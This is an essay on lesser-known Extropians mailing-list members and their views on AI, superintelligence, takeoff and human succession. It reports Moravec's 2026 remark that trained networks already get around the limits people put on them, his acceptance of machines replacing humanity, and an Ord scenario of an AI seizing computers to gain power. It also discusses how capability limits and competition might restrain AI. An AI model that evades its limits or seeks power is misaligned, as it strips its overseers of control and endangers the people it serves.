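# Lesser-known participants of the Extropians mailing list and their views on AI and superintelligence

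## The mailing list, its surviving records and the people surveyed

The Extropians mailing list was an e-mail discussion group for people who expected and welcomed technology that would remove most of the old limits on human life, including ageing and death. Perry Metzger, a specialist in computer systems and security, started it in 1991. Members discussed artificial intelligence alongside cryonics, nanotechnology and private law, and they quarrelled a good deal. The list was one of the first places where people argued at length about what machines much cleverer than humans would do. Some members, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson, later became famous for such arguments. Others with equally definite views are now known for something else or hardly known, including Metzger, the retired Intel physicist Tim May, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the novelist Damien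 Broderick.

The Extropy Institute, led by the philosopher Max More, sponsored the list. More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, confirmed that Metzger had started the list. The institute also held conferences and published a magazine, *Extropy*, which first appeared in 1988. Its members used "extropy" to mean, roughly, a system's intelligence, order and capacity for growth. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, called the list the institute's most popular service and included developing artificial intelligence, living longer and moving off the planet among the institute's goals. He also wanted to move beyond centralised government, as did many on the list.

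List members tried out their political ideas on each other. May (1997), in *Experiments on Mailing Lists*, recalled a market where members used a play currency called thornes to trade shares in one another's reputations, and a system of private courts where anyone could set up as a provider of justice. He gamed the market by spending his thornes to bid up the shares in "tcmay" and buying out an uninterested member for $15 in real money, and he held the largest portfolio by the time he left. He gamed the courts by founding a justice system with himself as its only member, which the rules allowed. Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, who later worked on similar rating schemes at the company Firefly, also took part in the experiments. May (1994), in *Extropians Justice*, blamed the legal code for dozens of the quarrels it should have prevented. He is only one witness, and an unsympathetic one, but the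 failures matter because several members later trusted similar arrangements to keep powerful machines in check.

In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, May (1996) writes that for most of 1993 the list carried more messages than Cypherpunks, a cryptography and privacy list that started in October 1992. May also quotes Ray Cromwell, who wrote much of the Extropians list's software and put its traffic at 150 to 300 messages a day before the legal system was introduced, most of them from a handful of people.

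The list then shrank. In September 1993, Cromwell (1993) described in *Re: META: Re: a horrible conspiracy revealed!* a plan to charge members $5 to $10 a year, because the list ran on a commercial machine that billed for processing, storage and mail. May thought the fee, once it came, drove people away. Wilson (1994) forwarded list statistics to Cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, and the report for 23 May to 3 June 1994 shows 24 messages from 21 people, about three a day. By January 1997, May had heard that the fee was gone and traffic had recovered to about 40 messages a day.

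### What survives

Almost nothing from the first five years is public. In June 1999 a long-standing member, Harvey Newstrom, explained that the list had once been only for paying members, who could not copy posts to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, quoted this and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Fehlinger (2001), in *Diminishing degrees of separation*, had heard a different reason, that early members had been promised anonymity outside the list, so opening anything from before 1996 would break an implied contract.

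If Newstrom's account is right, the posts are gone, but if Fehlinger's is right, old members may still have them on disk. At least a few people did keep copies, since May reposted a 1992 message a year later with its headers intact. Newstrom's description also cannot apply to the whole period, because the fee was still only a proposal in September 1993.

The open archives begin in 1996. In one of the earliest posts, *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*, More defends the list against a rival. By March 1997 anyone could subscribe by e-mail and read past messages on the web. The open archive of the original list has about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors, and its successor, extropy-chat, adds nearly as many again.

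May left the list in January 1994 after 19 months, and Metzger had gone by early 1994. Nearly everything they wrote there therefore falls in the closed years before that starting date, and can be read only where they or others copied it elsewhere. One example is *Libertaria in Cyberspace*, an essay of 1 September 1992 that May reposted on Cypherpunks (May, 1993). It argues that people who want to live under rules they choose will find more room on computer networks than on islands or oil rigs. The headers show an MIT address for the list and a date in the year 372, on a calendar that apparently starts with Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* of 1620.

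More often, only a reference to the original posts survives. When someone on Cypherpunks asked about superhuman machines in July 1994, May (1994), in *Re: "True Names," chat with Vinge, and Cypherpunks*, declined to repeat "points I used to make at length on another list (Extropians)".

In *Is "Extropian Greed" an oxymoron?*, Metzger (1997) told the list on 31 March that he had recently rejoined, and that he had left because he was spending his time praising wealth instead of acquiring any. Two months later, Metzger (1997) wrote that taking part in the extropian movement was so low among his priorities that he could not give it a number. He was still posting that September, in *Extropian views*, and in February 2002 Metzger (2002) complained about HTML e-mail in *Re: EXTROPY*. Between those dates he was absent long enough that Fehlinger, by then a regular, learned only by accident who had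 founded the list.

No known post by May dates from after January 1994. In 1997 he knew the state of the list only from friends who had stayed. *Recurrence in the universe* (May, 2002), which discusses physics and Nietzsche, was sent to a different list in August 2002. The archives are large enough that a post could have been missed, but nothing suggests that he returned.

### Vinge's claim and the terms around it

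Much of the list's talk about AI started from a prediction by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. He had spoken of a coming "singularity" since the 1980s, and in a 1993 essay he wrote that within thirty years people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Five years later he reduced this to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it existed, progress would take forms harder for people to understand than any past advance. He had borrowed the word from physics and mathematical modelling, where a singularity is a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed, and he did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

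The prediction rests on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. If people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design an even better one, and so on. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. Its end product is a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a program built to start the process by repeatedly improving its own design. It need not start out as intelligent as a person, as long as each round of improvement makes the next one possible.

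In a hard takeoff, AI goes from human level to far beyond it in days or months, while a soft takeoff takes many years. Vinge expected an extremely fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought much safer. His worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good, and each taking larger risks as the race neared its end. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

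Members also discussed uploading as an alternative to software written from scratch. Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer that runs it, perhaps much faster than the original. Sandberg called a technology dominant if it gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. Bostrom used "singleton" for a single agent or authority with final control over the world, whether a government, a machine or something else. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for an AI built to keep good goals as it grows more capable.

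The word "singularity" never had a settled meaning. When Gostin, a Cypherpunks member, asked in 1994 what it meant, Metzger answered that progress was accelerating, and the acceleration was itself increasing, so that at some point in the next century more would change in an hour than in all of history up to then. He added that the world would become incomprehensible "TO US", though people alive at the time would presumably not notice. Gostin (1994) took this to mean a curve of progress that finally goes vertical, which is the infinite reading that Vinge disowned. But if the people living through it notice nothing, the singularity exists only relative to an observer looking at a distant future, and it recedes as the observer approaches.

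Sandberg separated three meanings that members kept running together:

- **Transcension.** People become something completely different and unknowable, by augmenting themselves or by uploading.
- **Inflexion Point.** Progress follows an S-shaped curve, and this is the place where it stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
- **Prediction Horizon**, or Wall. After some date, people today can no longer predict or understand much of what happens.

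Unlike the first claim, the second implies that growth will level off. The third is about the forecaster's ignorance and would hold even if nobody ever transcended anything. Vinge accepted the horizon as part of what he had meant.

Sandberg thought Transcension the most dangerous of the three because it is the most overwhelming. In his view, too many discussions ended with someone declaring that nothing could be known about the world after the singularity, which stopped inquiry just as a believer's "It is the Will of God" does. The idea also encouraged people to see the singularity as destiny and to feel helpless. He was worried about the effect on people's thinking, since those who are sure they can neither foresee nor influence an outcome have no reason to prepare for it.

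### The discussion of 1998

Hanson, an economist, similarly complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in writing. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. The commenters, Vinge and anyone else who wanted to join debated the idea on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

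Vinge addressed each of the 13 commenters by name, so it is clear who wrote each comment. They were Gregory Benford, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Nick Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Robin Hanson, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hans Moravec, Mark Miller and Eugen Leitl were among the 34 but not the 13. Hanson's list of invitations does not include Metzger, May or the artist Natasha Vita-More.

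Vinge was surprised that most of the commenters accepted that people could build a machine as intelligent as a human, which his audiences had usually doubted. They objected instead to his second point, that superhuman minds would be beyond human understanding. He conceded that a more level-headed view had become more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years, though his intuition still favoured the strong version.

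Since hardly anyone had argued that human-level AI would never arrive, Vinge made the case himself. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that nothing would happen. The explanation he proposed was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the best possible performance of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under this rule, every tenfold gain in computing power adds the same fixed amount of performance, and large systems keep failing because they are too complex. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, but he suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers kept building deterministic systems piece by piece, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems became more like animals, unpredictable and produced by quasi-biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way. Modern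 neural networks, which engineers train rather than program step by step, fit the second description rather well.

### Who was on the list, and who was only read there

Moravec, who was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, is hard to classify. Members clearly knew his work. Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2* lists his essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" in a 1993 issue of the magazine, along with the first part of an interview with Miller, whom the index identifies with Xanadu, a hypertext project. Members discuss Moravec's slipping forecasts in *Re: Hans Moravec* (Atkins, 1999), and *Moravec article available* (Bradbury, 2000) recommends one of his articles as an introduction for newcomers.

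These are all citations of Moravec by other people. The open archives contain no known post by him, and we can't tell whether he posted earlier because the archives for those years are closed. When Hanson criticised *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), Moravec replied in the journal that had published the paper. He wrote, "I'm better at making up ideas than fighting for them" (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), which may be enough to explain why he would stay off a list like this one.

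Vita-More earlier wrote as Nancie Clark, according to the *Transhumanist FAQ*. An address that is probably hers, nancc@netcom.com, ties for the most messages in the 1994 statistics, with two. An address that is probably Chislenko's also appears in those statistics.

The table lists the years for which some evidence exists, so anyone active only before 1996 may look less involved than they were.

| Person | Field | On the list | Kind of evidence |
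|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | Robotics | No known post; read and cited | Own publications |
| Damien Broderick | Science fiction, popular science | Late 1990s onward | Commissioned comment, books, list posts |
| Natasha Vita-More | Art and design | Probably 1994 onward | Own publications, list posts |
| Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscience | Late 1990s onward | Commissioned comment, list posts, own publications |
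| Mark S. Miller | Computer science | Uncertain | Own publications, magazine interview |
| Alexander Chislenko | Software | By 1994, to 1998 or later | Commissioned comment |
| Tim May | Physics, cryptography | Mid-1992 to January 1994 | One reposted list essay, posts elsewhere, later recollections |
| Eugen Leitl | Chemistry, computing | Late 1990s onward | List posts |
| Perry Metzger | Computer systems and security | 1991 to about early 1994; 1997; 2002 | List posts, a definition quoted elsewhere, later writing |
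| Damien Sullivan | Not stated | By 1998 | List post reused as a commissioned comment |
| Michael Nielsen | Quantum physics | 1998 | Commissioned comment |

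## Superintelligent machines as humanity's heirs: Moravec, Broderick and Vita-More

Most people who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998 expected machines to match human intelligence eventually. Some list members and some writers they read went further and welcomed what would follow, because they thought superhuman minds would carry on what humanity had started. They disagreed about who those minds would be. Moravec expected robots to take over from people as children take over from their parents. Broderick thought nobody could see far enough ahead to be sure, though he hoped for greatly improved and very long-lived people. Vita-More wanted people to redesign themselves so that they would be among the superhuman beings.

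### Moravec's mind children

Moravec gave the idea its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988), where he called the coming world "postbiological" and wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The New Atlantis essay *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, whose subtitle refers to "the project to make human beings extinct", opens with that passage. Moravec welcomed the prospect. He thought of the robots as offspring that people would bring up, and he expected humanity, like an ageing parent, to fade away quietly.

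Moravec (1998) starts his argument with culture in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1*. Human bodies evolved over more than a million years to suit the village and the stone axe, but cultural change produced Manhattan and the microprocessor much too fast for biology to keep up. People already pass knowledge to one another outside their genes. Once robots could do every job, including designing better robots, knowledge could keep growing without any people. In his essay *The Age of Robots*, Moravec expected this to take about half a century and to roughly follow the order of animal evolution. Robots at the level of reptiles would come first, then robots that learn like mammals, then ones that model the world like primates, and finally ones that reason like humans.

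Moravec did not expect people to disappear at once. Vinge described the scenario planned for Moravec's next book, *Robot* (1999), as a soft takeoff in which old-style humans keep the Earth, with hard competition everywhere else. Some people would leave Earth and become "Exes", whom Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, describes as post-biological humans living in space, some of them in bodies like branching robotic bushes with trillions of atom-sized fingers.

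Those who stayed behind would depend on the law for their safety. Moravec told Charles Platt of *Wired* in 1995 that by 2040 there would be no job that people do better than robots, according to excerpts collected by Elon University. He also said that designing the machines, and the corporate laws to control them, would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". On this account, good laws would give people a comfortable retirement but would not protect them indefinitely. He thought the machines would eventually become "superintelligent wildlife" and spread back towards the Earth from space, turning matter into computing machinery as they came. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said.

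In "Pigs in Cyberspace", his 1993 essay for *Extropy*, Moravec argued that uploading would not save humans from being displaced either. An uploaded mind, he wrote, would still need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane. Simulating them takes computing power, so minds without such needs would outcompete uploads. An upload could keep up only by replacing its human parts one after another, and it would end up as just another AI.

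Similar ideas still cause arguments. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger program. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk to mean that machines should replace our species.

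### The exchange with Mark Dery

In 1993 the cultural critic Mark Dery asked Moravec how his robots would affect society and the economy. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical essay by an AI researcher who had been close to Chislenko, quotes the answer. Moravec called these effects largely irrelevant, since people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and "what really matters in the long run is what's left over". He asked whether the dinosaurs' extinction matters to us now. Dery replied that he would not equate failed reptiles with people on the lowest rungs of the economic ladder, and Moravec said that he would.

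Goertzel does not say where the exchange was published, but it most likely comes from Dery's work on *Escape Velocity*, his 1996 book about computer culture. Goertzel's version has at least one cut. Dery worded the comparison with the poor, and Moravec accepted it. A further remark, that some human cultures are worse failures than others, is outside the quotation marks and may be Goertzel's own comment.

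Dery's objection fits his comments in an online discussion of *Escape Velocity*, where he complained that the gap between a tiny digital elite and badly paid service workers was widening. He also called post-humanism "an altogether science-fictional notion (at least for the moment)", so he had little patience with people who used it to dismiss existing poverty.

Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate. The *Wired* interview gives this some support, because Moravec is unlikely to have put so much weight on laws to control the machines if he was wholly indifferent to what happened to people. However seriously he meant it, the argument is bad. Even if nobody today minds that the dinosaurs died out, the loss may still have been terrible for them. The same reasoning would also excuse any massacre as long as the killers had descendants.

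The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum raised a similar objection with Moravec in person at a debate in Germany, saying that such talk amounted to genocide against biological humans. The audience sided with Weizenbaum. Moravec recalled the debate in an April 2026 interview, after about two decades of near silence, and said he had thought at the time that no species lasts forever. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) retells the interview in Chinese.

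### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's dates rest on an estimate of how much computing a brain does. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job resembles that of the robot vision programs he had spent years writing. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The retina processes an image of about a million points, ten times a second. At each point it detects things such as edges and movement, which makes ten million detections a second.
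2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. In *Mind Children* Moravec chose a multiplier between the two, 10,000, and arrived at ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain.

His 1998 paper on computer hardware and the brain used the ratio of volumes instead, which raised the total to 100 trillion.

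To estimate when computers would match the brain, Moravec spent months in libraries working out how much computing a dollar had bought over the previous century. As Huxiu recounts, the curve ran from clerks with pen and paper through mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to silicon chips. He extended it until it reached the level of the brain, about forty years later. In *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030.

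The third step is the weakest, because nobody knew whether the rest of the brain computes as densely as the retina. But if computing power per dollar doubles every two years, even an estimate of the brain's computing power that is a hundred times too low makes the forecast only about thirteen years too early.

Moravec disagreed with his doctoral supervisor, John McCarthy, about how much computing power human-level AI would need. McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", believed that a 1960s mainframe running a million instructions a second would be enough once researchers had the right ideas. Moravec thought this was too little by a factor of ten million. He had worked on the Stanford Cart, a camera on bicycle wheels that stopped for 10 to 15 minutes to process its camera images before rolling forward another metre. After that, he found it hard to believe that seeing and moving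 were the easy part of intelligence.

Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from Apple desktop machines that ran at about ten trillion operations a second and cost some $5 million. A $700 graphics card passed that speed in 2017. A graphics card is only part of a computer, and its simple arithmetic operations are not quite what Moravec was counting, but cheap hardware clearly reached his original figure well before 2030. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions by the essayist Gwern, calls the forecast "remarkably accurate".

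His forecasts for robots were less accurate. In frontwheeldrive's *Robots Rising*, an interview that someone copied to the Extropians list, he expected specialised robots in many homes by 2008 and a first generation of general-purpose ones by 2018. Robot vacuum cleaners did arrive, but Moravec said in 2026 that his latest one was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s. Language models, which have no bodies, now write, program and prove theorems at the level of specialists, so the last stage he predicted has arrived before the middle ones. This fits his observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, that reasoning is easier for computers than perception and movement, but it fits much less well with his expectation that human-level reasoning would grow out of robots that could already see and move.

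The calculation also leaves out learning. According to one question on Gwern's list, which a language model wrote, Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a mind, while modern AI uses enormous amounts to train one. By his 1988 figure, a brain performs about 10²² operations in its first thirty years. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, some thirty times as many, and the model was still far from human level in most respects. Present methods seem to need much more computing than a child does to learn, but this is offset by running the finished model for millions of people, with little computing for each.

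Moravec himself thinks that AI is broadly on his schedule and that the rest will not take long.

### Broderick's Spike

Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and science writer, published *The Spike* in 1997 and a revised edition in 2001. The title refers to the shape of a graph of technical progress that climbs ever more steeply. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he put the Spike at around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020, and attributed these dates to a number of scientists. He was uneasy that they were so close to the dates favoured by people awaiting the end of the world, and he wondered whether the whole idea might be a cargo cult, the mistaken hope of being saved by a god in the machine.

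Broderick chose one of the meanings of "singularity" that Sandberg had separated, the horizon beyond which forecasts fail, and so he promised less than Moravec about what lay beyond it. He wrote that perhaps none of the lessons of history would apply there except game theory and the laws of physics. He hoped that people might make whatever goods they needed, and so have no reason to steal, and that they might rewrite their own DNA and stop dying of old age. He spent most of his comment defending this last hope against readers who think that life would lose its sweetness without death. He answered that freedom does not need slaves to give it value, and that ordinary people, with more time, would take up the learning they now put off.

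These heirs would be people, and many of them might already be alive. Vinge agreed with Broderick about death and could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand. But to live a million or a billion, he wrote, he would have to become "something greater, ultimately something much, much greater". Given enough time, the two kinds of heir, improved people and new minds, might therefore be hard to tell apart.

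Broderick advised people to argue about all this early and in public. He thought progress would accelerate sharply only later, so there was still time, but people who put off thinking about it because it seemed frightening or silly would lose the chance "to keep our hands on the reins". This advice is hard to reconcile with his idea of the singularity as a horizon. Bostrom pointed out in the same discussion that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to steer towards one version of it over another. Broderick can answer this only by treating the horizon as a limit on detail, so that people could still foresee enough to steer. Most of what he wanted them to discuss also concerned the decades before the singularity. We are now about six years into the range of dates he gave, and the public argument he asked for is happening.

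### Vita-More's redesigned people

Natasha Vita-More approached the subject as an artist and designer. She and Max More had interviewed Vinge in 1997, so she knew the case for superintelligent machines well, but she started from the human body and asked what a person would want to change about it. Her main answer is *Primo Posthuman*, a design for a future body that she first drew up in 1997 and later revised. It has replaceable genes, skin that resists environmental damage, upgradable parts, and a choice of gender. An accompanying chart gives the new brain 100 quadrillion synapses, compared with 100 trillion in a present-day brain, and several viewpoints running in parallel instead of a single track of awareness.

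A thousandfold increase in synapses, if it worked, would presumably make a person superintelligent. The same person would exist before and after, so no successor would replace them. This is far more appealing than Moravec's version to anyone who wants to be around for the future, but it depends on memory and character surviving extensive rebuilding.

Vita-More later worked on a small part of that problem. In 2015 she and Daniel Barranco reported an experiment on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They exposed young worms to the smell of benzaldehyde, which leaves a lasting preference, cooled them to very low temperatures, then revived them and tested them as adults. The worms still responded to the smell as trained. The result is evidence that at least one kind of memory is stored in physical structure that can survive a complete halt in activity. It matters most for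 cryonics, however, and a worm with 302 neurons is far simpler than a person.

Moravec had already doubted that enhancement could keep people in the lead. He argued that competition would press enhanced people to discard whatever slowed them down, including their human parts, and that a mind built from scratch would have no such parts. *Primo Posthuman* is a design for an individual and does not address his argument about competition between populations. Moravec has no wish to try uploading himself, and said in 2026 that it sounded uncomfortable and rather painful.

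### Chislenko's very fast insects

All these hopes assume that growing technical power will produce greater intelligence, but Alexander Chislenko doubted that more computing would be enough. In 1998 he imagined that programmers could already model the intelligence of a small insect and would have a million times the memory and speed in forty years. "All we'll get," he wrote, "is a lot of very fast insects." He thought anything better would need better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent, or designs that evolved automatically. He expected automatic evolution to be too slow for some uses and too unsafe for others, such as controlling nuclear power plants.

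Chislenko distrusted extrapolation in general. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. He thought forecasters had been excited in turn by population, energy use and space travel, and that each had slowed down soon after it became fashionable to plot. Vinge replied that computing was different because there was a plausible link between powerful hardware and superhuman intelligence, but Chislenko was asking whether that link existed.

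In a post to the list that September, Finney (1998) suggested that if computers could be given problem-solving methods as good as those people use, and their total power then grew to millions or billions of times that of humanity, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. He did not say where those methods would come from. Neither did Hanson, who replied that even this growth would mean a doubling only about every two years, which might be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

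They came from neural networks, whose builders write a learning procedure that adjusts millions or billions of internal connections until the network predicts its training data well. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020, had nearly the same design, but GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger and was trained with far more computing. It could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, which GPT-2 mostly could not. Running GPT-2 a million times faster would only have given the equivalent of many very fast GPT-2s, in line with what Chislenko said. Greatly increasing the computing used for training, however, produced a more capable model.

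Chislenko was right about fixed programs but too pessimistic about automatic design. He recognized that it could overcome his objection, but underestimated how fast it would be. Computing power alone does not explain the progress since 1998, because people still had to invent the learning methods and keep improving them. Chislenko's objection also still applies to Vita-More's chart, since a thousand times more synapses would help only if someone, or some process, worked out how to connect them.

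Moravec had missed the same thing. He expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people wrote for particular abilities, and with that approach the fast insects would have been a serious problem for him. Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec thought the idea was silly, like building a bamboo control tower and expecting aeroplanes to land. He told his interviewer he was surprised that such networks had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

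The surprise undermines the most benign part of Moravec's forecast. He had pictured humans as parents who could set every detail of their machine children's motives by programming them. Nobody programs a trained network's motives that way, and Moravec observed in 2026 that such networks already get around the limits people put on them. He doubts the limits will work very well and thinks people will have to make way for the machines in any case.

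## Many competing intelligences instead of one ruler: Sandberg, Miller, Chislenko and May

Moravec expected the machines that succeed people to compete hard. Several other participants thought competition could also protect people by stopping any one machine, company or government from ruling everyone else. Sandberg argued this from how technology spreads, Miller from markets and computer security, and May from cryptography. Yudkowsky thought that machines able to improve their own intelligence would upset any such balance of power.

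### Why a small group would struggle to stay ahead

Sandberg's 1998 comment on Vinge is mostly about inequality. People who get a useful technology first gain an advantage that makes them more likely to get the next one early too. If this repeats faster than knowledge spreads, one small group could end up far ahead of everyone else. Sandberg accepted this reasoning but thought it left out the forces that help followers catch up.

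New technology usually spreads along an S-shaped curve. At first only enthusiasts and the rich use it, then the number of users climbs steeply and levels off once a large share of people have it. His example was the mobile phone in Sweden. Swedes still called it a *yuppie-nalle*, a yuppie's teddy bear, because in the 1980s hardly anyone but the rich had one. By 1998 a large share of the population did, and owning one no longer meant anything socially. Newer technologies also seemed to be spreading faster than older ones, though he warned that this had to be compared with how fast new ones appear.

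Trade and open publication help followers too. Someone who sells information still has it, and even a group that is better at everything gains by specialising and trading with a weaker one. Scientists publish their results, so newcomers can build on them. Sandberg admitted that people with advanced knowledge might trade it mainly with each other.

His last point was that as knowledge grows, a project needs experts from more fields. A small group will lack some of these experts, and if it hires them it will no longer be small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

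AI has weakened this last point the most. Sandberg was thinking of human experts, who take decades to train. A single language model now contains expert knowledge of many fields, and its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows, so a company with a few thousand employees might do the work of a small nation. Sandberg noted that he had assumed little about amplifying intelligence, which would speed up growth but might also speed up the spread of technology.

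Sandberg also liked the outcome he predicted. In an August 1997 list post, he preferred "a cambrian explosion of new kinds of beings" to a small elite that leaves everyone else behind, though he didn't object to belonging to the elite himself. According to Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, he later sat on a panel about whether superintelligences would converge or diverge.

### Four conditions for a dominant technology

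Sandberg then listed four conditions that a technology must meet to be dominant:

1. No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
2. The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing a similar or competing technology.
3. The owner can detect attempts to do so.
4. The owner is clearly willing to use it to dominate, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

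Sandberg thought nuclear weapons had failed this test, because the United States could not control their development worldwide. It had the only bombs for four years, yet did not attack the Soviet programme, and learned of the first Soviet bomb test only when aircraft picked up the fallout. He expected superintelligent AI to fail the test in the same way, since there would be plenty of earlier research, competing groups and early prototypes.

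The leading AI companies of 2026 are not far enough ahead to shut out rivals. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one capability index. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at 169 points and Google's at 166. Google's newest model had scored 157 in early September.

Followers outside these companies are not far behind either. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag by finding when a public proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open model was 93 days behind, and several major open releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at release.

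Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts a similar lag into a difference in ability. It measures ability by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. That is a real advantage, but far too small to prevent others from developing AI, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

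The other conditions are harder to check. Companies cannot reliably see what their rivals are training in private, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lead may be longer. Companies also depend on chips, electricity and courts that other people control, so there are many ways to stop them. Willingness is hard to judge because a company that planned to dominate the world would be unlikely to announce it.

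### Miller's markets and restricted programs

Miller reached a similar conclusion by thinking about how programs should deal with one another. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) observed that computer science and society share the central problem of combining scattered knowledge and coordinating what many parties do. Societies have worked on it for thousands of years, and markets are one of their better answers. They therefore proposed "agoric" systems, from the Greek for marketplace, in which programs buy services from one another and charge for their own. A useful program would earn enough to buy more computing time, while one that nobody paid would run out. Agoric, a software company Miller later helped found, publishes the paper and a companion on how programs could bid for processor time and storage.

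They also hoped that markets would produce better AI. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) looked for an evolutionary process that could create more competent systems than people can design directly. Chislenko thought progress beyond fast insects might require such a process. Miller and Drexler compared biological ecosystems, markets and EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that rewrote its own rules of thumb, and favoured a market in which programs trade directly. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that he would have given EURISKO a 5% chance of starting the singularity. One of EURISKO's rules earned a high rating by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries, and a market of programs needs a way to prevent this sort of theft.

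Miller's answer was to limit what each program can access. He gave a talk, "Computer Security as the Future of Law", at the Extropy Institute's 1997 conference. Laws forbid theft and punish it afterwards, but a well-designed computer system can make it impossible to attempt.

Suppose a woman wants an AI agent to pay an $80 electricity bill. On most computers the agent would log in as her, and could then empty her account or read her mail. Under Miller's approach, object-capability security, she instead gives it access only to a small program that can pay the electricity company up to $80 in total until Friday. The agent can use this program but cannot alter it. It may pass the job to another agent, but it cannot pass on powers it does not have. If an attacker takes over the agent, the worst they can do with her money is pay the electricity company $80 she did not owe.

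This works only if the underlying system enforces the limits, which is possible at least on a small scale. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system core that manages permissions this way, does what its specification requires. But such a proof can't stop an agent from persuading the woman to give it her password. Agents are also more useful when they have wide access, so people will be tempted to grant it. A much more intelligent agent would presumably be better at persuasion, so Miller's method is most reliable among agents of roughly similar ability.

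Miller later wrote a book on these ideas with Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson, and Duettmann (2024) published an updated version, *Gaming the Future*. One chapter, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, responds to a scenario by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an AI breaks into computers and uses them to gain power. It treats civilisation as a game of voluntary cooperation that non-human players are gradually joining. According to the chapter, even with secure computers, the rules must suit many kinds of intelligence with different goals.

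But voluntary exchange mostly helps those who have something to offer. If machines do every job better and more cheaply, as Moravec expected, people will have to live on what they own, and they will need the machines to keep respecting their property.

### Chislenko's market of minds and Sullivan's companies

Chislenko wanted the same principle to apply within minds as well as between them. His ideal future was "a free-market Society of Mind". "Society of Mind" was AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made up of many simple agents, none intelligent by itself. Chislenko's agents would pursue different goals and coordinate without coercion. He feared that the alternative was a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", a reference to the hive mind in *Star Trek*. In his Hypereconomy project, agents would exchange detailed descriptions of how useful a thing was in a particular situation, information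 that a single price cannot express.

He presented this as something to build, and asked for more research on contracts, game theory and systems of many agents. It would not necessarily preserve anyone in particular. He expected large, stable systems to dissolve into temporary combinations of small parts, and advised people to think of themselves as processes rather than fixed identities.

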